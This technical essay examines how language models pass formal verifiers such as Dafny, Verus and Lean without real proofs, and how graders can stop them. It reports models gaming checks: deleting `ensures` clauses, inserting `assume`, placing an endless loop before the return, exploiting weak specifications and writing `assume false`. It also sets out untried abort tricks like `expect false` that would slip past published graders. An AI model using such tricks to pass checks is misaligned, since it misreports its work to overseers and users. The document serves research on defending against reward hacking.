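`TryMax` may now fail only on an empty array, where no largest element exists. Since `Max` requires a non-empty array, its body can be `m :- assert TryMax(a)`, with no runtime check that might halt the program.

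The table shows which versions of `TryMax` Dafny should accept. N is the length of the array, and the second and third contracts include the first.

| Body of `TryMax` | Success ⇒ Q | plus N > 0 ⇒ success | plus 0 < N ≤ 1000 ⇒ success |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct loop, failure on an empty array | passes | passes | passes |
| always returns a failure | passes | fails | fails |
| returns a failure on empty arrays and above 1,000 elements | passes | fails | passes |
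| `expect false` | passes | passes | passes |

Since `expect false` still passes everywhere, the stronger contract works only together with a proof that the routine returns.

Q must also be strong enough to rule out wrong results. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a maximum routine whose contract requires only a non-negative result, so returning 0 for [5, 3, 7] is acceptable. Bursuc and colleagues found a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates that returning an empty list always satisfied.

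### Which aborts a contract should permit

A contract should permit an abort only for a cause outside the routine's control or for an input that the contract specifies. The proof should rule out every other abort, including one caused by a bug in the routine.

Resource exhaustion is the clearest external cause. Midori ended a process that ran out of memory, because code for handling such failures rarely gets tested and often doesn't work. Programmers could still choose to handle a failed allocation, for example when requesting a large buffer. Permission to stop should cover only a real shortage reported by the system. It should not cover a Java body that throws its own `OutOfMemoryError` when memory is still available, or the limit of 1,000 elements in body (c), which the programmer chose.

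A contract can also permit an abort when external code violates its documented guarantee, as in the earlier wrapper around `Random`. To test whether an `expect` qualifies, a programmer can temporarily add that guarantee to the external routine's contract and change the `expect` to an `assert`. If the verifier proves the `assert`, the original `expect` can fail only when the routine violates its guarantee. Body (b) and version 2 of Max fail this test because they call no external code.

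Finally, a routine may abort on inputs that its contract names in an "aborts only if" condition. If that condition is N > 1000, body (c) is legitimate, and callers can see the limit. The person who needs the result should choose the condition, because a programmer could choose `true` and then write body (b).

Under this rule, Cloudflare's proxy could have kept its limit of 200 features only if the limit was a stated condition that the code supplying the file had to check. The Ariane Board reached a similar conclusion about the measuring units, whose specification did not mention the limits of their software. It wrote that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that doing so would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

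## What AI models have done to pass verifiers

Language models have passed verifiers by changing the specification, by assuming what they had to prove, and by adding a loop that never ends. There appears to be no published case of a model passing by aborting. But an endless loop gets past the verifier in the same way as an abort, since the call never returns and the postcondition never has to hold.

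### Generating 6.9 million verified programs

The endless loops come from VeruSyn, a project that generated training data for models that write Verus proofs. As Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, explain, human-written Verus code is scarce. The open-source systems verified with it add up to fewer than 200,000 lines. They therefore had a model write the programs, the specifications and the proofs:

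- They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on about 10,000 verified programs from an earlier dataset.
- They gave the model only the opening of the prompt they had trained it on. It continued by inventing a Rust program and then writing a version with proof annotations. They stopped when 95% of the latest 500 programs were duplicates.
- Verus experts wrote close to 1,000 sample programs, each illustrating one feature from the Verus tutorial, and the model wrote thousands of variations on each.
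- They removed duplicates, ran Verus on the rest, and let the model try once to repair each program that failed.
- They trained a new model on the results and repeated the process with it.

The models generated 43.2 million programs, 14.7 million of them unique. Verus accepted 7.7 million of the unique programs, and 6.9 million remained after an update to a newer version of Verus. The share of unique programs that Verus accepted rose from about 22% in the first round to about 72% in the second.

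Di and colleagues had too many programs to read, so they used Verus and an automatic cheat checker to select which ones to keep. A rising pass rate can come from better proofs or from more cheating, and Verus alone cannot distinguish the two. They write that without the checker, a model "will tend to cheat more and more". This is plausible because each round trains the model on programs that passed the previous one, so it learns from any cheat that gets through, but they give no figures for the effect. They also observed that smaller models were especially prone to cheating.

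### Changed specifications, added assumptions and endless loops

The most common form of cheating was changing the specification. In one example, a model deleted the keyword `ensures` from a lemma about the size of a set. The postconditions then became extra preconditions, which left nothing to prove. The checker catches this by comparing each function's specification before and after the model's edits.

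Models also added assumptions. One function had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. The model wrote a loop that returned false on finding a number that was too large, but it left out the loop invariant. After the loop, it used `assume` to state that every number was below the threshold. The loop looks correct, but Verus would have accepted the same assumption after an incorrect loop. The checker rejects any new `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom` or `assert(false)`. Verus has to prove an `assert(false)`, but can do so only in unreachable code or from contradictory assumptions, so the statement is still a warning sign.

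The endless loop appeared in a task much like Max, which was to return, for each position in a list, the largest number so far. The model wrote an ordinary loop to compute the answer, without the invariants that a proof would need, and then put an infinite loop before the return. Applied to Max, the trick looks like this:

```rust
fn max(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
    // ... contract as before
{
    let m = a[0];
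    loop {
        assert(true);
    }
    m
}
```

No execution gets past the loop, so Verus treated the postcondition as proved. A model produced this vacuous pass, and like body (b), the code never returns, whatever the input.

Verus now rejects endless loops because it requires every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which an endless loop cannot satisfy. Di and colleagues had another model add the missing clauses to their dataset, and about 800,000 programs were lost in the update. Not all of these necessarily contained endless loops, because the new version of Verus also reorganized its library and the model may have failed to repair some legitimate programs.

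Like any termination check, the new rule does not stop aborts. VeruSyn's anti-cheating policy also does not mention panics or exit calls, but this omission matters less in Verus than it would in Dafny. When panics are disallowed, the two ways to get body (b) accepted rely on `assume(false)` and `external_body`, and the checker rejects both.

### What the vericoding benchmark checked

Bursuc and colleagues tested existing models without training them. Each model received a file with gaps for the code and proofs, and a script inserted its answers. The script searched the answers for known ways around the verifier before running it. If an answer failed either check, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually with up to five attempts in total. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks and 44% of the Verus tasks, both well above the rate for Lean.

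The paper describes four kinds of cheating that the checks were meant to address:

- A model may turn off the proof with `assume(false)` or, in Lean, `sorry`. The script rejects such answers.
- It may weaken a postcondition to `ensures true`. The script prevents this by not letting the model edit the specification.
- It may copy an implementation that the specification gives away. In Dafny and Verus, declaring the specification's functions as ghost code partly prevents this, because compiled code cannot call them.
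- It may open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would turn the specification between them into a comment. Bursuc and colleagues anticipated this trick, but no model used it.

The checks against assumptions were essential for the Verus tasks. The example tasks in the paper come with the placeholder body `assume(false); unreached()`, the same combination that gets body (b) past Verus, so a model could have passed the verifier by returning the placeholder unchanged.

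Bursuc and colleagues also read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In these cases, a valid proof did not show that the program met the original task's intended requirements. They found no cheating beyond what the script had already caught, but do not report how often it caught any.

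### Training a model on Dafny's verdicts

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used the verifier's output to train a model. He started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and 618 programming tasks with Dafny specifications. A solution received a reward of 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed the contract or contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, an attribute that turns off verification.

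On 265 tasks that Tan kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. To find out why, he examined the model's answers to five of these tasks at each checkpoint. The answers had become short and repetitive, and several exploited the specification. The specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a function that computed the remaining area of a farm, so the model called that function.

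Tan calls this specification hacking, whereas Bursuc and colleagues describe models as "correctly" giving trivial solutions to weak specifications. They disagree mostly about whom to blame. The program that returns 0 fully meets the specification, so the fault lies with the specification. But an abort would pass even if the specification were perfect.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, revealed little of the solution and were not too easy. Training on these was much harder, and the average reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 before falling to 0.097 by the end. In a later experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% after.

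### The argument that models will learn to abort

The case for expecting aborts has four premises:

1. The verifier accepts a program that aborts.
2. The grader does not reject the construct that causes the abort.
3. Nothing runs the program, so the abort goes unnoticed.
4. Training rewards the pass.

If all four are true, a model that happens to write an abort earns a reward for it and becomes more likely to do so again.

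Whether the verifier accepts an abort depends on the language. Dafny accepts `expect false`. Verus rejects an explicit panic by default, but it does not rule out every panic in library code. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that every function in an access-control system returns a result. Verus's standard library specifications did not guarantee this for any of the library functions the system used. The researchers had to modify those specifications and assume, among other things, that memory allocation never panics.

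However, a hidden panic of this kind does not help a model cheat. If a memory allocation call might panic, Verus still requires a proof of the postcondition for the case where the call returns. An abort helps a model cheat only if it lets the verifier assume something the code has not established, as `expect` does.

The lists of forbidden constructs mostly cover unproved assumptions. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a set of proof tasks about distributed systems, checks for `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` and `axiom`, including an `admit` imported under another name and an `assume` hidden in a macro. These are examples of what the checks flag, and models did not necessarily use them. Its list does not need to include aborts, because the model is not allowed to change the executable code.

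Graders for code generation need to consider panics, exceptions and exit calls. The Dafny prompt in the vericoding benchmark forbids `assume` and `{:axiom}` by name, along with "other verification shortcuts", but does not mention `expect`. The Verus prompt comes closer, since it forbids `unimplemented!()`, which panics. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits for unchecked assumptions, which do not obviously include `expect`, because its assumption is checked at run time.

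Tan's reward compiles and verifies each program but never executes it. VeruSyn's filter uses only Verus and the cheat checker, so it doesn't run the code either. In the vericoding benchmark, only some of the Lean tasks come with unit tests, and Bursuc and colleagues did not apply those tests for their largest Lean source, which has 4,006 tasks.

As for the reward, Tan's training method shows how strongly it could favour an abort. For each task, the model writes eight solutions, and each one receives an advantage:

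```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose seven honest attempts earn 0 and one program containing `expect false` earns 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the aborting program's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6. If three of the honest attempts also pass, its advantage falls to 1, and if all eight programs pass, it is 0. Training therefore reinforces aborting most strongly on tasks that the model cannot otherwise solve.

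The table applies the four premises to the three projects.

| | Di and colleagues (Verus) | Bursuc and colleagues (Dafny tasks) | Tan (Dafny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the verifier accept an abort? | not an explicit panic, by default | yes, with `expect` | yes, with `expect` |
| Does the grader's published list name it? | no, but it names the usual workarounds | no | no |
| Does anything run the program? | not as part of the filter | no run described | no |
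| Does a pass influence training? | yes | no | yes |

Only Tan's project meets all four conditions. If his filter rejects only the constructs he names, body (b) would have received the full reward of 1.

### Whether a model would try it

Training can reinforce only what the model has tried, so the argument also depends on the model writing an abort at least once. Tan estimates that his first run called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times. If each call checked a different program, a trick that occurred in one program out of 10,000 would have come up about 20 times.

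His results suggest that the models did not learn to use `expect false`, which should work for almost any Dafny method, whatever its postcondition. A model that had learned this could have passed nearly every task, and its reward would have risen towards 1. Instead, the reward in the second run fell to 0.097, and the larger model ended with 69% of the held-out tasks unsolved. Aborts may have accounted for a few of the passes, but they cannot have become a general strategy. A small model may write `expect` too rarely to learn that it is rewarded.

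The endless loops in VeruSyn are evidence in the other direction, because a model there found a way to pass without returning. Models have also used exit calls to cheat on ordinary tests. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models had learned during training to end a test run early with a success status, so the tests appeared to pass. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models had cheated on its programming tasks, for example by altering the scoring code. Neither report concerns formal verifiers, but both are reasons to doubt that a model would ignore an easy loophole.

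The lack of published cases is weak evidence that aborts do not happen. A grader that does not check for aborts records them as successes, so only someone reading the programs would notice. Tan read answers to five tasks. Bursuc and colleagues read 40 Dafny successes, five from each of eight sources, and would probably have noticed an `expect false`. But if 2% of the Dafny successes had contained an abort, a random sample of 40 would have had about a 45% chance of including none. A limit like the one in body (c) would also be easier to overlook than an `expect false`, because the rest of the program is a correct solution.

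A search for `expect` in the Dafny programs that passed would give a first count, but none of these projects reports having made one.

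## Grading generated code so that an abort earns nothing

A search for the word `expect` would catch bodies (b), (c) and (d) of Max, but it would also reject harmless runtime checks and miss an exit call hidden in an external method. Every defence has gaps of this kind, so a good grader needs more than one.

### Fixing the contract

A grader must first make sure the model proved the contract in the task and not an easier one. The most reliable way is to ignore the model's copy of the contract. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 43 software repositories in Lean, where an agent writes code and proofs between special markers. The grader copies only the text between the markers into a fresh version of the repository and discards any changes the agent made elsewhere. The vericoding benchmark also inserts the model's answers into gaps.

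If the model returns a whole file, the grader has to compare its contracts with the originals. Ma and colleagues, who train models to write verified Dafny and Python programs, compare the parsed clauses, so reformatting a clause is harmless. Dropping, weakening or adding one counts as a violation.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test for an agent that writes Dafny programs and repairs them using the verifier's error messages. The new set of clauses only has to include all the original clauses, so the agent can write contracts for helper methods. On its own, this test would accept a Max with the extra clause `requires a.Length <= 1000`, which excludes every array on which body (c) aborts. The acceptance rules also forbid changes to the supplied specification, and a language model reviews each file, so the extra clause might still be caught.

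In some languages the supplied contract can also forbid aborts, through `normal_behavior` in JML, `exits \false` in ACSL, `no_unwind` in Verus or an ordinary function in SPARK. Each of these sets R to false only for the endings it covers, so the verifier rejects (b), (c) and (d) as printed but may allow other endings. For example, a Verus function marked `no_unwind` can still make an exit call. Dafny has no clause against `expect`, so a Dafny grader needs another defence.

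### Turning every expect into an assert

A Dafny grader can get the same effect by verifying a second copy of the program, in which every `expect B` has become `assert B`. Body (c) turns into this:

```dafny
{
  assert a.Length <= 1000;   // was: expect a.Length <= 1000;
  // ... then the loop of body (a)
}
```

Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because the contract allows longer arrays. Body (b) becomes `assert false`, which also fails. Body (d) fails as printed but passes once its loop has all the invariants. The grader compiles the original file, so a correct program keeps its runtime checks.

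In the two-exit formula, the conversion sets R to false for every `expect` in the file.

The grader has to change `expect` to `assert` in helper methods as well, or Max could call a helper that begins with `expect a.Length <= 1000`. It also has to change `m :- expect TryMax(a)` to `m :- assert TryMax(a)`.

Dafny once had a similar setting, `/noCheating:1`, which a manual page on linuxmanpag.es describes as treating all assumptions as assertions. The description mentions `assume` statements but not `expect`, so rewriting the program is safer than relying on the option.

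Conversion can reject legitimate programs for two reasons. First, the solver may fail to prove a true condition without a hint, in which case the grader can return the error and let the model add the hint. Second, no proof can establish a check on external code, such as the wrapper around `Random`. If the task permits such checks, its author should name them in advance so that the grader does not convert them.

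The conversion misses aborts that do not use `expect`, such as a call from `Max` to an external method `Exit` whose postcondition is `false`.

The same idea works with other verifiers. In SPARK, the grader can change `pragma Assume` to `pragma Assert`. In a C program for CBMC, the grader can put `assert(0)` before every call to `exit()` or `abort()`. A C version of body (b) then fails, and so does (c) if the test program allows long arrays.

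### Scanning the program

Most published graders look for forbidden constructs in the source text. An early example comes from Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*. They removed the assertions and loop invariants from 782 Dafny programs and asked models to restore them. An attempt succeeds if it meets three conditions:

- Dafny verifies the program.
- The program still has all its original `requires` and `ensures` clauses.
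- The model has not used `{:verify false}` or `assume false`.

The rule does not require the executable code to stay the same. A model that inserted `expect false` at the start of a method would meet all three conditions.

Ma and colleagues use the same programs and close this gap for the same task. Their audit rejects any change to the executable code, so it should reject an added `expect`, which is executable. In their harder task, the model writes the code as well as the proof, so the audit has no original method body to compare with and depends on a list of forbidden constructs.

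Breen and colleagues' filter searches the program text for `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `assume` and `{:extern}`. It blocks the external `Exit` method but not `expect`, so bodies (b), (c) and (d) would all pass.

A scan also has to distinguish what the model added from what was already there. Ma and colleagues remove comments and string literals and then compare the submission with the supplied program, so an `assume` written by the task's author does not count against the model. The supplied program needs its own scan, because the model can exploit what the author left in it. For example, if the program declares an external `Exit` with the postcondition `false`, a generated `Max` can call it without adding any forbidden construct. Ma and colleagues discarded seven programs from the harder task because such a construct remained after they removed the method bodies.

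According to Dafny's user guide, `dafny verify` checks only the files on the command line unless the user adds `--verify-included-files`. A model that can write several files could also hide a helper with a false contract in an included file, and Dafny would accept the contract without checking it.

The command `dafny audit --compare-report` can help with the comparison, because it fails if its findings differ from those in a saved report. A grader could save the report for the supplied program and reject submissions that change it, as long as harmless edits don't change it too. This would detect a new external declaration with a contract, but not a new `expect`.

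### Allowed lists

For a grader, a list of permitted constructs is usually better than a list of forbidden ones. It rejects harmless constructs that nobody thought to include, but a list of forbidden constructs lets through whatever its author forgot.

Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, and Ye and colleagues' grader accepts only Lean's three standard axioms, plus any that the curators have approved for a particular task. This check rejected 368 results. The most common cause was `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code instead of having Lean's trusted core check a proof. In one task, GPT-5.5 used it to show that looking up each of 58 characters gives back the right position. The claim is true and the tactic is legitimate Lean, so the strict rule rejected some valid work.

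For Max in Dafny, an allowed list could contain declarations, assignments, `if`, loops with invariants, `assert`, `return` and calls to methods that follow the same rules. The list excludes `expect`, external declarations and any way of aborting that a future version of Dafny might add. It rejects (b), (c) and (d), but it also rejects a correct loop followed by a redundant `expect`. A grader can permit such checks by allowing `expect` and relying on the conversion.

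An allowed list is less practical in Rust, where many ordinary library calls can panic. It makes more sense there to have the verifier prove that the code never panics.

A scan should also confirm that the proof is about the code that will run. While developing *Vero*, Ye and colleagues found a shortest-path submission that defined the function, for the proof, as whatever cost the specification required, without giving an algorithm. This made the main theorems trivial. The submission then used the attribute `@[implemented_by]` to make the compiled program run a real algorithm. The output matched the reference program's on 20,440 generated graphs, so tests could not have exposed the trick.

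The same attribute could attach a function that panics to a correct definition of Max, much as `code abort` does in Isabelle. The grader now rejects every submission that uses the attribute in its implementation code.

### Checking whether the return is reachable

A grader can insert `assert false` before each return, including the end of the body. The assertion can hold only at a point that no execution reaches. If Dafny proves it, no call ever returns from there:

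```dafny
{
  expect false;
  assert false;   // Dafny proves this, so the body never returns
}
```

This exposes body (b) but not (c) or (d). Short arrays reach the end of (c), so Dafny cannot prove the assertion.

The grader should insert these assertions in a separate copy of the program. Dafny assumes that an asserted condition holds in the code that follows, even after failing to prove it, so an `assert false` before a return would make the postcondition trivially provable.

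If Dafny fails to prove `assert false`, this does not establish that the return is reachable. The following body aborts on every array:

```dafny
{
  m := a[0];
  expect a.Length * a.Length == 2 * m * m;
  expect exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == m;
  expect forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] <= m;
}
```

For a non-empty array, the first condition would make the square root of 2 a ratio of two whole numbers, which is impossible. Solvers don't handle products of unknown integers well, so Dafny would probably not detect this, and `assert false` would remain unproved. The body would still verify, because the last two checks supply the postcondition. Body (b) is easier to expose because its proof already depends on the contradiction.

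A more specific assertion can expose (c). Suppose the grader inserts `assert a.Length != 5000` before the return. Dafny can prove this in body (c), because execution gets past the `expect` only when the length is at most 1,000. In body (a) the proof fails, as it should. The grader has to guess a length that causes an abort, but one assertion covers every array of that length.

### Vacuity checks in existing tools

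Several verifiers can search for unreachable code automatically. Boogie, which Dafny uses to check its proof obligations, does this with its `/smoke` option. According to Debian's *boogie(1)*, Boogie then inserts `assert false` in some places and tries to prove it, by default for up to ten seconds per attempt.

Frama-C has a similar option, `-wp-smoke-tests`, which *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. In one example, the contract of `main` requires it to return 0, but the code calls `exit()` and then returns 42. Frama-C verifies the program, and the smoke test shows that the `return` statement is unreachable. To reproduce this in version 29, users must switch off the clauses about exits and termination that Frama-C now generates by default.

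The smoke tests skip any branch that contains the annotation `assert \false`, which programmers use to mark dead code as intentional. A model could exploit this by writing `exit(0)` followed by that annotation. Frama-C would prove the annotation, and there should be no warning. A grader therefore has to forbid the annotation, as VeruSyn's filter does for Verus. Blanchard and colleagues compare their method to testing, because it can reveal a problem but cannot guarantee that there is none.

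Certora's optional sanity check tests whether any path reaches the end of a rule without reverting. It should flag a token whose transfers always revert, but not one whose transfers revert only above 1,000 tokens.

In Kani, a user can place `kani::cover!()` after the call to `max`, and Kani reports whether any input in the harness reaches that line. If Kani reports that the line is reachable, the solver has found an input that reaches it, which is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove `assert false`. If no input reaches the line, the call never returns within the harness. The check would also expose a body that calls `process::exit(0)`, if Kani treats the exit as CBMC reportedly does.

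Dafny's `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` analyzes a finished proof instead of inserting assertions. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* describes the theory behind this kind of analysis, which could work in any verifier based on weakest preconditions. Dafny's developers recommend setting the option in a project file, but a grader should set it on the command line, which overrides the project file, in case the model can edit that file. Without `--allow-warnings`, a warning should then make verification fail.

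### Running the program

One test run exposes body (b). For a body that aborts on a fraction p of random inputs, the probability that n independent tests include at least one abort is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each test has a probability p = 0.1% of triggering an abort, 200 tests find one with a probability of 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Reaching 95% takes at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 tests. For small p, the number of tests needed to reach 95% is about 3/p.

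| Share of inputs that abort | Chance that 200 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 29,956 |

The share depends on how the grader generates inputs. If it never creates arrays of more than 100 elements, p is 0 for body (c), and no number of tests will trigger the abort. If it picks lengths evenly between 1 and 10,000, about 90% of the tests will abort. An abort on one particular value is much harder to find. If Max aborted only when `a[0]` was 123456789, and the elements were random 32-bit integers, the grader would need about 13 billion tests for a 95% chance of triggering the abort.

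Body (d) as printed passes every test because its loop is correct. The broken version, which only sets `m := a[0]` before its checks, aborts 90% of the time on random arrays of ten different numbers, so three such tests would catch it with a probability of 99.9%.

Verifier-generated tests may be worse than random ones at exposing aborts. Dafny's `generate-tests` command gets its inputs from the verifier, which assumes that every `expect` condition holds. For body (c), any input it finds for the loop should therefore have at most 1,000 elements. The test generator in *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* may have the same limitation.

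The grader also has to recognize an abort. It should run the generated code in a separate process, keep the expected answers outside that process, and count a test as passed only if a correct result comes back. A crash or a missing result is a failure whatever the exit status, because code that calls `exit(0)` exits with a success status even if it has produced no result.

Printed text is no more reliable. `dafny test` prints `PASSED` after a successful test, but a failed `expect` prints the programmer's own message to the same output. A script that only searched for `PASSED` could accept a program containing `expect false, "PASSED"`.

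The best published evidence from running verified Dafny programs comes from Breen and colleagues, who compiled their agent's solutions to Python and ran them on the tests from the original programming competitions.

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed all tests | Exceeded the time limit | Exceeded the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (100 tasks) | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium (100 tasks) | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

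None of the 127 programs failed because of a wrong answer, and no reported failure was a crash from a failed `expect`. This suggests that the agent did not rely on aborts, although a program that timed out may never have reached an input that would trigger one.

The results also show that treating every missing result as a failure can penalize slow programs that may be correct. Breen and colleagues attribute the slow runs to inefficient algorithms, which the specifications do not forbid, and to slow Python versions of Dafny's data types. A grader that checks only correctness could rerun such programs on smaller inputs or with more time.

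Here is how the defences compare on Max:

| Defence | (b) always aborts | (c) aborts above 1,000 elements | (d) loop, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract that forbids aborts | rejects | rejects | rejects until the loop has its invariants |
| `expect` converted to `assert` | rejects | rejects | rejects until the loop has its invariants |
| Banned list without `expect` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
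| Allowed list without `expect` | rejects | rejects | rejects, even with a full proof |
| `assert false` before the return | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 200 tests on arrays of up to 100 elements | rejects | accepts | accepts |

### A score that ranks cheating below silence

During training, a grader also has to decide how much each kind of failure should cost. Ma and colleagues score each submission as follows, where each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise:

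```
score = Ω − 1 · [audit failed]
          − 3 · [proof check failed]
          + 2 · [verified, with both checks passed]
```

Ω is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the proof is complete. The grader sorts the proof obligations into five categories, such as postconditions and array bounds, and takes a weighted average of the share proved in each. If the two postconditions of Max were the only obligations, proving one of them would give an Ω of 0.5. The grader counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model cannot raise Ω by adding easy ones.

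| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with both checks passed | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after a change to the contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Forbidden construct | −2 or less |

In one episode, the model had to implement a method `q` that takes natural numbers x and y with y − x > 2 and returns a natural number z such that x < z² < y. For x = 4 and y = 8 no such z exists, since 2² is 4 and 3² is 9. The model found this counterexample and wrote `assume false` as the body. Dafny accepted the program, so Ω was 1. The proof check found the assumption, and the model had also left out a method it was supposed to keep, so the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. A grader that relied on the verifier alone would have given the program 3.

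On its next turn, the model noted that `assume false` was on the list of forbidden constructs and considered whether other uses of `assume` might be allowed. It also considered returning a correct value for some inputs and using "a trick" for the rest, which is the idea behind body (c). It reached its length limit before submitting anything.

An `expect` would have been such a trick. The model could have set z to any number and written `expect x < z*z < y`, which Dafny would accept without proof. Ma and colleagues describe three families of forbidden constructs: unchecked assumptions, statements without proofs (including external declarations), and directives that exclude code from verification. An `expect` does not clearly belong to any of them. If the scan does not look for `expect` and the model had restored the missing method, the program would have scored 3.

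Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the proof check is "only as strong as the construct list". Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. During training, the rate for the largest model (35 billion parameters) fell to almost zero, and they conclude that the model stops using shortcuts that no longer earn reward. That conclusion is reasonable for the constructs on the list, but an abort missing from the list would not count as a failure, so the falling rate does not show whether the model still uses such aborts.

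After training, the largest model solved 93.5% of the 124 held-out Dafny tasks that required both code and proof, up from 66.1% before. It left eight unsolved, so it had probably not learned to use `expect false` everywhere. This is weak evidence, because some tasks also require proofs of lemmas, where Dafny does not allow `expect`.

### What the published graders cover

None of the four graders names `expect` in its published rules.

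| Grader | `expect` | Panics and exceptions | Exit calls | Does it run the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues (Dafny) | not named | not named | not named | no |
| Breen and colleagues (Dafny) | not in the filter, but the reviewing model might object | not named | blocks external declarations | yes, but acceptance does not depend on it |
| Ye and colleagues (Lean) | Lean has no equivalent | panics not named | no place for them in pure functions | no run described |
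| Ma and colleagues (Dafny and Nagini) | covered only if the model may not change the code | Nagini rejects undeclared exceptions | blocks external declarations in Dafny | the model can, but the score ignores the result |

The gap matters less in Lean, where a panic's default value must satisfy the specification, but the earlier `maxNat` function should still pass all the checks that Ye and colleagues describe.

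Ma and colleagues do run some code in a further experiment, where the model also has to fix a bug in a real Python project. They grade the fix with the project's own tests, which the model cannot see. Those tests do not test the separate Nagini program that contains the proof.

Stricter checks also cannot change the fact that no program that always returns can satisfy the contract of the method `q`, so a model can earn full marks only by cheating. Ye and colleagues let agents instead submit a machine-checked proof that no implementation can meet the specification. The benchmark's curators then review the task. For `q`, a proof that no natural number has a square between 4 and 8 would be enough.
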